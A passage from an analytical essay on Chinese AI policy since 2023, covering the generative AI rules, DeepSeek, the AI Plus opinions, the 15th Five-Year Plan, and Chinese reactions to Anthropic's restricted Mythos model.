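| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
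| User data | No profiling of users from what they type | No such ban |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, with suspension or termination of service in serious cases | Suspension in serious cases, with no fines beyond those in other laws |
| General approach | State support for innovation in algorithms and frameworks | "Equal emphasis on development and security", with "tolerant and cautious" regulation |

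The change on training data probably mattered a great deal to developers, because it replaced a guarantee that nobody could give with a duty to make an effort. The narrower scope also helped them, since a company could now build and test a model without following the rules until it offered a service to the public. Removing the fines was a smaller concession. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, a very small sum for Baidu, and the regulators kept the power to suspend a service.

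The government had made it easier to build a chatbot, but it did not soften the political requirements. The draft said that AI content must "reflect" socialist values, and the final text said that services must "uphold" them. The final text also extended this duty to users and added harm to the nation's image to the list of forbidden content. It listed national security among the rules' purposes and allowed the authorities to block foreign services that broke them. Companies still had to pass a security assessment before launching any service that could influence public opinion. Zhang thought China was the only country with such a licensing requirement.

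One of the additions may reflect American pressure. The final rules encourage Chinese innovation in chips and the use of "safe and reliable" ones, whereas the draft did not mention chips. The new passages are not binding, and neither text names the United States, but somebody involved in the revision evidently thought that rules for chatbots should support the domestic chip industry.

### The planning ministry and AI Plus

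The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, signed second. Singer and Sheehan take the order of signatures as a sign of bureaucratic influence, and the NDRC's place as evidence that economic recovery had become more important than control. The party also wanted officials to assess how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence before issuing them, and the NDRC's growing role was part of that effort. China meanwhile delayed its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

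The Carnegie Endowment's study of the CAC's two earlier AI regulations shows that other agencies had also joined in issuing the final versions of those. A new signatory can add its own clause, as the market regulator probably did in 2021 with a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. The economic planners' participation was new in 2023. It suggests that the drafters were thinking about growth, but it is much weaker evidence that they feared the United States.

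Zhang argued that the rules did little to protect the public and served mainly to signal to companies, investors and local officials that the government wanted the AI industry to grow. Zhang had reason to doubt that the government would be strict, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Eleven companies reportedly had approval to offer services by early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, although the increase may only mean that more companies applied.

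The phrase "AI Plus" entered national policy in March 2024, when Premier Li Qiang used it in the government's annual work report, though Singer and Sheehan date it to the Central Economic Work Conference that December. It adapted an earlier slogan, "Internet Plus", and was at first a rallying cry that did not divide work between ministries. The government set detailed targets only in August 2025. AI Plus was mainly about using existing models, whereas a government that had simply panicked about ChatGPT would presumably have paid more attention to building a better one.

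### Singer and Sheehan's four periods

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control of AI when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. When China's leaders think the country is behind, they need companies to catch up and help the economy grow. When they are confident, they think the industry can bear stricter rules. Control also loosens when the economy is weak and tightens when it is strong, since a government can more easily risk damaging an industry in a boom. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

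| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economic data | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year; China's share of world investment in AI start-ups rises from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017 | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3 per cent in 2020 and 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Fines, investigations and the first AI regulations |
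| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 and 5.4 per cent in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3 per cent in June 2023 | Softer rules and a larger role for the NDRC |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Near the frontier after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek | Venture investment in AI start-ups falls by almost half in a year | Unclear, with early signs of tighter control |

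Singer and Sheehan's theory explains why the same government could punish its technology companies in 2021 and accommodate them in 2023. It also treats American success as a real cause of Chinese policy, because ChatGPT ended the government's confidence of the crackdown years. But they quote no official who described being shocked by ChatGPT, and they infer the government's mood partly from the same policies they use it to explain.

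They say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, so both always pointed to the same policy. Their own figures do not entirely fit this claim. The economy was growing well between 2017 and early 2020, yet regulation was light. Growth then fell to 2.3 per cent in 2020, the year the government stopped Ant's stock-market listing. In both cases policy followed confidence in technology more closely than it followed growth.

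That favours the part of the theory about the United States, though both cases have other explanations. There was little AI for regulators to control in 2017, and the 2020 crackdown had separate political causes. The fourth period should be a better test, because the technology looks strong and the economy looks weak. Singer and Sheehan do not predict which will outweigh the other.

The strict draft of April 2023 also fits the theory poorly. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than four months and the economy was weak, so under the theory the CAC should have been loosening its controls. Singer and Sheehan reply that the regulators were following their established approach until others objected. This is plausible, but it means that the CAC was still worried about control when other parts of the government were more worried about growth.

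### Fear for the regime

Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* finds that China feared losing ground to the United States in technology and strategic competition, and also feared that ChatGPT would threaten official ideology and the security of the regime. According to Zeng, China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability while trying to improve its own technology.

Manfredi-Sánchez and Morales cite several articles from 2023 in which Chinese scholars expressed the second fear. Two of the scholars called ideological security "an extremely important task" for the party and thought generative AI could threaten it. Another warned that ChatGPT could make room for "ideological infiltration and interference by Western countries". A fourth, Wen, argued that because ChatGPT came from a capitalist society, China should answer the ideological risk by promoting its own AI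 industry. On this view, a domestic industry would serve censors as well as engineers, since the party can control a Chinese chatbot much more easily than an American one.

Zeng's account differs from Singer and Sheehan's largely over the starting point for comparison. Singer and Sheehan expect a government that feels behind to loosen control, but China introduced its first binding rules on generative AI just when it felt behind. The July text was stricter than having no rules but looser than the April draft. The two anxieties Zeng describes explain this mixture better than a single cycle does, because the July text relaxed the draft's requirements on training data but kept strict political controls.

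The party's fear for the regime was less clearly a fear of the United States. The CAC had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, mainly because of how Chinese companies were using them, and Ernie Bot has to follow the same political rules as any other chatbot. The party would have worried about an uncensored chatbot even if a Chinese company had invented it. The orders to Tencent and Ant are better evidence of fear of the United States, because they targeted an American product.

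Officials may also have become less afraid of chatbots as they learned more about them. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does much less damage than a post that millions of people share. Some of the later relaxation may therefore have had nothing to do with the American lead or the economy.

### Whether Beijing was alarmed at all

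*China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT*, written in the spring of 2023, disputes that China's leaders were badly frightened. After ChatGPT appeared, the government warned against excessive hype and made it legally riskier to offer similar products. In December 2022 it floated a large package of chip subsidies, but backed away a month later. By March it seemed to have decided to help a few companies more without giving the industry as a whole more money. Huawei's chief executive said in February that the company would concentrate on industrial AI rather than chatbots.

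The article also gives an economic reason for calm. Manufacturing makes up more than twice as large a share of the economy in China as in the United States. ChatGPT seemed most useful for office work and professional services, so it may have looked less impressive in Beijing than in Washington. On this view, American observers were projecting their own excitement onto the Chinese.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Strict regulation could mean that the government did not care about winning a race, but it could also mean that the government feared for its ideological control, which is Zeng's explanation. Small subsidies could likewise reflect either a lack of concern or a lack of money, and some local governments were too short of cash to pay salaries. The state did put $7 billion into YMTC in early 2023. The article also appeared before the July rules, which are the best evidence that the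 government wanted Chinese generative AI to succeed.

Even so, later evidence supports the same view. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) reported on a visit to China by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI. Many researchers there felt that Beijing had yet to "wake up" to the importance of advances in AI. Todd thought that more government investment could close much of the remaining gap with the United States. The researchers may have said this because they wanted funding, but they said it two years after ChatGPT, by which time an alarmed government would probably have done more.

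China's leadership became more openly concerned about the risks of AI itself. In July 2024 a meeting of senior party officials called for a system to supervise AI safety. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI safety in Geneva that May, but the talks stalled. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese sent mostly diplomats.

### Fear of the United States or the economic slump

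ChatGPT appeared as China's economy was entering its worst slump in decades. Property investment fell by 10 per cent, foreign investment turned negative in 2023, and people protested against the government's pandemic lockdowns in November and December 2022. Zhang gives both the slump and the American chip controls as reasons for lenient AI rules, though either alone might have been enough.

The American lead cannot by itself explain why the text changed between April and July, because the CAC already knew what OpenAI had achieved when it wrote its strict draft. The new factor in those months was opposition from scholars and companies. The record youth unemployment of June came too late to explain the main revisions, because the CAC had approved its final version internally on 23 May. But economic trouble was clear well before then, and other agencies may have made changes after that date.

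Policy outside AI suggests that officials were also trying to restore business confidence. Zhang describes stimulus packages and a broader easing of regulation in 2023, including a proposal to loosen controls on sending data abroad. Worry about American chatbots alone would have given officials little reason to relax rules in unrelated fields. The NDRC's larger role and the industrial focus of AI Plus are also consistent with an effort to restore confidence.

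However, China also thought it was behind from 2017 to 2020, and it regulated lightly then even though it was not in a slump. That and the new passages on chips suggest that a sense of being behind can make the government more lenient even in good times. The slump better explains why Beijing wanted to help business in 2023. Fear of the United States may explain why AI was one of the businesses it most wanted to help, particularly since the government had been willing in 2021 to destroy most of the private tutoring industry.

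The comments that the NDRC and other ministries made on the draft would be much better evidence than any of this. If the ministries mentioned unemployment more often than they mentioned OpenAI, that would strongly support the economic explanation. But Chinese agencies do most of this work in private, as the Carnegie Endowment found with the earlier regulations.

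## DeepSeek and the plans of 2025 and early 2026

Chinese leaders became more confident after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. The government then issued the AI Plus opinions in August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, both of which give AI a larger role than earlier policies had. Anxiety about American models therefore cannot be the only cause of such plans. If it were, the plans should have become rarer or less ambitious as the anxiety eased. This evidence is imperfect, however, because officials kept worrying about chips while they grew more confident about models.

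### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

DeepSeek was a small, little-known start-up connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, its R1 model seems to have surprised China's leaders, who took it as a sign that the country had largely closed the gap that ChatGPT had opened. The leaders invited prominent AI figures to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. This evidence again comes from the leaders' behaviour rather than their testimony, but that behaviour changed quickly and in public.

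R1 also weakened the most pessimistic Chinese argument of the ChatGPT years. Huang and Yao had warned that countries unable to import advanced chips would struggle to catch up, yet DeepSeek had more or less caught up despite American export controls. Some Chinese writers began to treat the chip shortage as an incentive to innovate. In the September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng argued that limited computing power had pushed Chinese engineers to develop better algorithms, and gave DeepSeek as the main example.

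State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Doctors used them to help plan treatment, hotel groups to serve customers, and officials to search for missing people. Liaoning province promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Singer and Sheehan liken the rush to the one that followed the 2017 plan, when the same kinds of organisations wanted to show they could deliver what the leadership had asked for.

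The authorities also began to guard the company. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports, and leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures are a sign of anxiety about losing people and secrets to the United States, but also of confidence in Chinese AI, since a government takes such steps when it thinks it has something worth stealing.

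### Xi's Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo held its study session on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. According to the official account, translated by CSET, Xi Jinping claimed a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength and in the next sentence told his audience to "face disparities head-on". Business Recorder gives the second phrase as "recognise the gaps". Xi did not say how large the gaps were or which country was ahead.

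He wanted China to close its gaps through breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, so that it would control its own AI hardware and software from end to end. He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a broad industrial base, many places to apply AI and a huge market. The 2017 plan had listed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

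Specialists disagreed about how much American pressure lay behind the speech. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Paul Triolo called the passage on chips and software a direct response to what Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat. Triolo thought they feared falling behind just as Washington was preparing rules that would give it a veto over where advanced AI could be developed and used. Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed since 2018. The official account did not mention large language models, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work). The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition.

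Toner's reading seems better on models, since leaders preoccupied with American chatbots would probably have invited a chatbot developer. Triolo may still be right about chips, but Xi demanded Chinese control of core technologies at the 2018 session, four years before the export controls of October 2022.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in the same forum that DeepSeek's success had not changed the government's strategy. Loke thought China believed it could win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without reaching AGI first. This would explain why the government did not respond to ChatGPT by putting its main resources behind a few chosen companies.

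Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that China's leadership had never done so before. Official accounts of this kind often include a sentence or two on safety, but this one had a whole paragraph, calling for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Chinese leaders evidently had worries about AI besides who was ahead.

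### The AI Plus opinions of August 2025

AI Plus began before R1 was released, so DeepSeek's success did not create it. The State Council (2025) set out the policy in opinions dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later, which cover six areas.

| Area | Examples of measures | Problem they probably address |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, open datasets, AI in quantum technology and 6G | Slow progress from research to products; foreign competition |
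| Industry | AI in design, production, farming, finance and logistics | Need for new sources of growth |
| Consumption | AI phones, computers, cars, home devices and companions | Weak consumer demand |
| People's livelihoods | AI for jobs that lack workers, tutoring, diagnosis, elder care and childcare | Ageing, labour shortages and uneven public services |
| Governance | City management, disaster warning, public security and pollution monitoring | Public safety and political control |
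| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations | American influence over AI abroad |

The opinions call for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027, and for AI to be widely and deeply integrated with all six areas by the same year. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90 per cent and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, which would support the party's goal of basically achieving socialist modernisation.

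The State Council did not say what the percentages are percentages of, so it is hard to tell how demanding they are. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, computers, connected cars and wearables. If the rate is the share of people who own at least one of these, much of the increase could come from people replacing their old phones. If it is the share of companies in which agents do useful work, 70 per cent by 2027 would be very hard to reach. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) treats the 2030 figure as a target for using AI across 90 per cent of wide parts of the economy, but the State Council's text refers only to devices and agents.

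Rivalry with the United States is the most likely main motive in only one of the six areas, global cooperation, and the opinions never mention the United States. Some of the supporting measures at least partly respond to American export controls. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in AI chips and the software that runs on them, very large computing clusters, and more efficient ways to train and run models. Other measures, such as long-term investment funds, stock options for AI staff, clearer property rights in data, and AI education at every level, address weaknesses at home.

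The State Council put the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, in charge of coordinating AI Plus, whereas the science ministry had led work on the 2017 plan. That choice also suggests that growth is the main purpose. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, nonetheless sees AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan. Ministries soon added plans for single fields. In one, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, they promised to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

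### AI and computing in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The CCP Central Committee (2025) approved its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and the government published the outline on 13 March 2026, as CGTN's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan highlights digital intelligence and human development* (2026) reported. Both dates followed the usual schedule, so any American influence would be in the plan's content.

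AI has a much larger place in the five-year plan of 2026 than in the previous one. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The increase is weak evidence of anxiety, because the 2021 plan came before ChatGPT and almost any government writing a five-year plan in 2026 would have mentioned AI more often.

In its analysis of the development environment, the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated into English by EUCLERA, warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever. It calls for China to secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Chinese officials often use "hegemony" to mean American power, though the chapter names no foreign country.

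The chapter's list of domestic problems is more concrete. Demand falls short of what the economy can supply, jobs and incomes are under pressure, and the population's changing age structure makes growth and governing harder. Property, local government debt and smaller banks remain risky. The chapter does not describe China as behind in AI.

The longest passage on AI infrastructure is about computing power. The government plans to develop clusters of data centres at national hubs, study whether to build very large AI computing clusters, and set up a system to monitor and schedule computing power across the country. It also wants to plan data centres together with renewable electricity, buy computing services for public bodies, and reduce costs for small firms.

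Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, argued in the DigiChina forum that export controls had pushed the drafters towards efficiency, because China has to get more out of the chips it already has. But much of the waste had domestic causes. Local governments raced to build data centres, often with little regard for demand or grid capacity, and Chinese organisations tend to run their own small data centres. Schaefer cited estimates that put the use of cloud services at about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. Beijing would have had reason to stop this waste even without export controls, but the controls made doing so more urgent.

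The plan calls for better AI model designs, cheaper training, and closer coordination between the people who make models, chips, cloud services and applications. It mentions AGI only in a phrase about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, pointed out that the government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Drafters who believed that the United States was about to win a decisive race to AGI would be unlikely to mention it so briefly, unless they wanted to hide their concern.

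The plan uses its most urgent language about supplies, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list. It appears in the next section, with quantum technology and other frontier sciences, and the first item there is high-performance AI chips. Leaders again seem to worry more about chokepoints than about AI itself, as they did from 2020 to 2022.

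Some public money already favours domestic suppliers. According to Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. This support would be hard to explain without the fear that Washington might withhold more chips.

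The AI Plus chapter, by contrast, is mostly about Chinese society and the economy. It keeps the six areas from August 2025 and includes robots for industries that lack workers, AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics, and AI for elderly and disability care. New devices and "AI experience centers" are meant to encourage people to spend. An American breakthrough could make these measures more attractive, but China would have an ageing population and cautious consumers even without one.

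The targets are also more modest than those of 2017. The plan's table of main indicators has no figure for the AI industry. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which is meant to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. Research spending is meant to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, compared with 9.1 per cent in 2025. Both targets are "anticipatory", unlike the binding ones for grain and carbon emissions.

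MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an "air of confidence" in the plan. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were catching up and did not want to be too far behind the United States. This seems to conflict with Singer and Sheehan's account, in which the party was already confident about AI in 2021. The two accounts are compatible if Sun was thinking of science as a whole, but they also show that outside observers can be imprecise about when the mood in Beijing changed.

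### Di Dongsheng and adoption abroad

Di, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, explained how China could compete even without the best models. He often exchanges views with officials from the NDRC and other ministries, so his essay may reflect ideas that planners had heard, though it is not evidence that they accepted them.

Di thought the United States still had a slight advantage. He compared the American pursuit of AGI, in which a general model is supposed to achieve sudden enlightenment and become godlike, to the Daoist search for immortality. He compared Chinese companies to skilled craftsmen, improving one port, mine or hospital at a time. He expected the American AI boom to end during the 15th Five-Year Plan, as the dot-com bubble had, and thought China would probably be able to counterattack in chips within five years.

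Di argued that data and cash flow may decide the contest in the long run. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and the country that gets data and revenue from them will improve its AI faster. China should therefore use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure, "even at a loss if necessary", to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, from self-driving cars and household robots to surgical and even military systems. Di likened the free release of Chinese models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside".

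If cash flow decides the contest, Di's proposal to sell at a loss makes sense only if customers stay when prices rise. Free software also may not bring in data, because users can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending anything to its developer. His plan would probably work better for cars, robots and cloud services than for the open models he praised.

Official policy is milder. The AI Plus opinions and the Five-Year Plan both include help for developing countries, but their AI provisions don't mention selling at a loss. The plan also includes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a commitment to explore building computing infrastructure abroad.

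Di believed that China was catching up in every field, but he was anxious about talent. American salaries draw away China's best mathematicians and AI researchers, and he thought this could decide the competition.

### Doubts that China can meet the targets

Singer expected AI Plus to fall short, mainly for lack of money. Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and indebted local governments could not easily make up the difference. The earlier Internet Plus campaign had benefited from rapidly growing venture capital and from technology that already worked, such as mobile payments. AI takes longer to introduce. A hospital, for example, may need months or years to fit a model to its medical procedures, its computer systems and the law.

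The financial part of this argument quickly became outdated. Triolo wrote for DigiChina in March 2026 that bank loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Several Chinese developers of AI chips and models had also listed on the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges that winter. But banks and stock market investors usually prefer companies that already have products to sell, so the new money may do little to support the slow work of adapting AI to hospitals.

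Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, found the Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". For instance, it calls for state-funded projects to share scientific data with companies but does not specify who will decide which companies receive it. Murphy also noted that the plan devotes a chapter to making companies the main force in innovation, a goal that took up a single phrase in the previous plan. He took this as a tacit admission that the problem was getting worse.

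In her introduction to the English translation of Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati suggested that China might have its own AI bubble. She described Xi's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems as no less messianic than the American belief in superintelligence. If she is right, hope explains the breadth of AI Plus more than fear does, and local officials have a strong incentive to report adoption whether or not it is useful.

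### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, two months before the government published the Five-Year Plan, several of the people who build China's leading models met in Beijing at AGI-Next, an event hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. According to ChinaTalk's abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

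Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question". Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes his answer as "Below 20 percent", with the comment that even 20 per cent was very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also puts his estimate below 20 per cent, while the ChinaTalk translation gives it as 20 per cent. In all three versions, Lin treats 20 per cent as optimistic.

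His main reason was compute. Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. American companies could use much of it for research on the next generation of models, while his own side used most of its supply to meet existing commitments. A team in that position can refine known methods but has little compute left for experiments that may fail. Lin thought the shortage might have one advantage, because poor teams have to make their algorithms and hardware work together more efficiently.

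Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He said Chinese developers had done well with open-source models and felt good about it, but most American models were closed. Tang had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong and had good reason to sound upbeat, which makes his warning more credible than it would be from someone without that incentive.

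Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that the speakers generally warned that the gap remained wide and could grow, but disagreed about the future. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent scientist who had worked at OpenAI, thought the chance of a Chinese company leading the world was "quite high", because Chinese teams quickly reproduce and often improve what others discover, as they did with electric vehicles. He still wanted better Chinese lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), more business customers willing to pay, and more researchers willing to take risks. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead the next major change in AI methods.

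Few of these remarks amount to strategic anxiety. When the moderator asked Lin whether the widening compute gap frightened him, he replied that people in his field could not let themselves be afraid. He was content for Qwen to solve real problems even if it was not the best in the world. The panel discussed the American lead as a scientific and commercial problem and said little about national security. Wang Li, writing about military AI in 2017, had described a similar lead as a step towards foreign control.

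### Why the engineers were gloomier than the officials

The engineers and officials were partly answering different questions. The moderator at AGI-Next asked who would have the world's leading AI company. The State Council wanted to spread AI through the economy, and a cheap model that is nearly as good as the best is good enough for most of that work. Someone could therefore expect China to succeed in spreading AI but fail to produce the leading company.

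Engineers also deal with the shortage of chips directly. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model the company would be using in three years, because a chip would take them that long to produce. He did not know and would not commit himself. The models' basic design did not change, and he now regrets not pushing the chip team harder. Officials can see that DeepSeek matched American models, but they cannot see the chips that Alibaba failed to design or the experiments that Chinese laboratories could not run.

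A national plan is also meant to encourage the people who will carry it out. Telling the provinces that China had a one-in-five chance would make them harder to mobilise, and the 2022 Peking University study had disappeared within a week after bluntly comparing China with the United States. Lin evidently felt some of the same pressure, since he remarked that speakers at such an event were not supposed to pour cold water on everything. Officials may therefore be more pessimistic in private than their published plans suggest.

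Pessimism can also be useful to engineers, because a forecast that China will probably lose for lack of chips strengthens the case for getting them more. The moderator, Li Guangmi, ended the panel by appealing for more capital and compute for Chinese AGI research, and Tang suggested that the government could give talented people more time for innovation.

The summit came too late to have much effect on the Five-Year Plan, since the party had approved the plan's proposals three months earlier. But the drafters must have heard similar complaints before, because the plan includes domestic AI chips, studies for very large computing clusters and support for high-risk basic research, which is close to what Lin and Yao Shunyu said China needed.

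## The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos models since April 2026

On 7 April 2026, less than four weeks after China published its Five-Year Plan, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists the first participants, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but no Chinese company.

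Earlier American successes had been easier for China to examine. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and anyone could buy a ChatGPT login on Taobao. The ZTE ban and the chip controls restricted products that Chinese engineers had been buying for years and knew well. But they had never used Mythos, so they had to judge it from what Anthropic chose to publish.

Being behind was also more directly dangerous than in 2023, when a Chinese company without a good chatbot lost time and perhaps customers. In 2026, a Chinese bank without Mythos had to worry that someone else would use such a model to break into its systems. This worry is closer to strategic anxiety than most of the Chinese self-examination over ChatGPT was.

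### The first reactions

Chinese technology writers mostly believed what Anthropic said about Mythos. ChinaTalk, which translated a range of early comments, described the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls, and some people in China call its Claude models the "anti-China AI". But Chinese programmers like its coding tools and use them even though Anthropic does not officially offer them there. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold Mythos, arguing that publicising the threat would make people prepare for it, while releasing the model could cause a disaster. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged correctly.

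Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary for entrepreneurs, published a gloomier article. Its author argued that start-ups had come to assume that the best models would always be for sale at a price millions of people could afford. If that were no longer true, companies behind the frontier could not train their own models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and would find it harder even to learn how the best models worked. The author called it an illusion that other companies, "especially Chinese ones", would soon catch up.

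This is a stronger case for a growing lead than Huang and Yao's, which overlooked how much OpenAI had gained from Google's published research. A leader that neither publishes its methods nor sells its best model gives followers much less to work with. But the Founder Park author conceded that the prediction would be wrong if AI companies still need to sell their best models to make money. In June, after keeping Mythos-class models from the public for about two months, Anthropic released one with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5.

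Other commentators focused on the business. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, pointed out that Glasswing participants would eventually pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Mythos and $125 per million tokens of output. Both prices were well above those of Anthropic's previous best model. The account took this as a sign that a strong enough model could reverse the fall in AI prices, which would benefit any company able to build one.

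China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC gave the bluntest warning about national security. They argued that Glasswing members could find weaknesses, share what they learned and repair their systems early, while Chinese security companies had to do everything themselves. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run a lot of open-source software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws, so they would stay exposed for longer. The analysts also expected the gap in security technology to widen, partly because China is short of specialists.

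IDC's argument is strongest on the delay before Chinese organisations can get fixes. Maintainers of open-source software normally publish their fixes, and a Chinese hospital can install them like anyone else. China is at a disadvantage before a fix is published, and in software that only Chinese organisations use, which Glasswing members have little reason to check. IDC also advises technology companies, some of which would gain if Chinese organisations spent more on security.

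Not everyone in the security business saw the exclusion as hostile. A researcher using the name Wen'an told the outlet X.PIN that, if Anthropic's account was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. Wen'an then admitted this was an exaggeration and said it made sense for large companies to test their defences first.

There is less evidence of what officials thought that spring. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters in May that China's exclusion had raised concerns about attacks on Chinese software and financial systems. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had heard conflicting accounts from people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials apparently treated Mythos as another hacking tool of a kind they knew how to handle, while others seemed "pretty shook".

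At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises the New York Times report on the exchange, which alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the request is better evidence of official concern than any article, because think tanks close to the state do not usually ask foreign companies for favours without a reason. But the officials were guessing about Beijing's role, and China could have wanted Mythos for defence, attack or study.

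### The June order and self-reliance

In mid-June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign organisation access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic temporarily switched both models off. About two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic later reached a settlement with the administration. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told the South China Morning Post that the brief restrictions were meant to protect infrastructure (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*).

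The order changed little for China directly, since Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. Its main effect was outside China, where businesses in countries friendly to the United States learned that Washington could cut off a model they relied on with almost no notice. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) saw an opportunity for cheaper Chinese models. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

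The order gave Chinese writers who favoured self-reliance a better example than the dispute over distillation, which they were still arguing about in May. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories in February of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and in April the White House issued a memorandum against the practice. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replied that the campaign showed American anxiety, since American companies spend billions of dollars on training a model and do not want a rival to get similar abilities cheaply. It also accused the Americans of double standards, because the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on a Chinese one.

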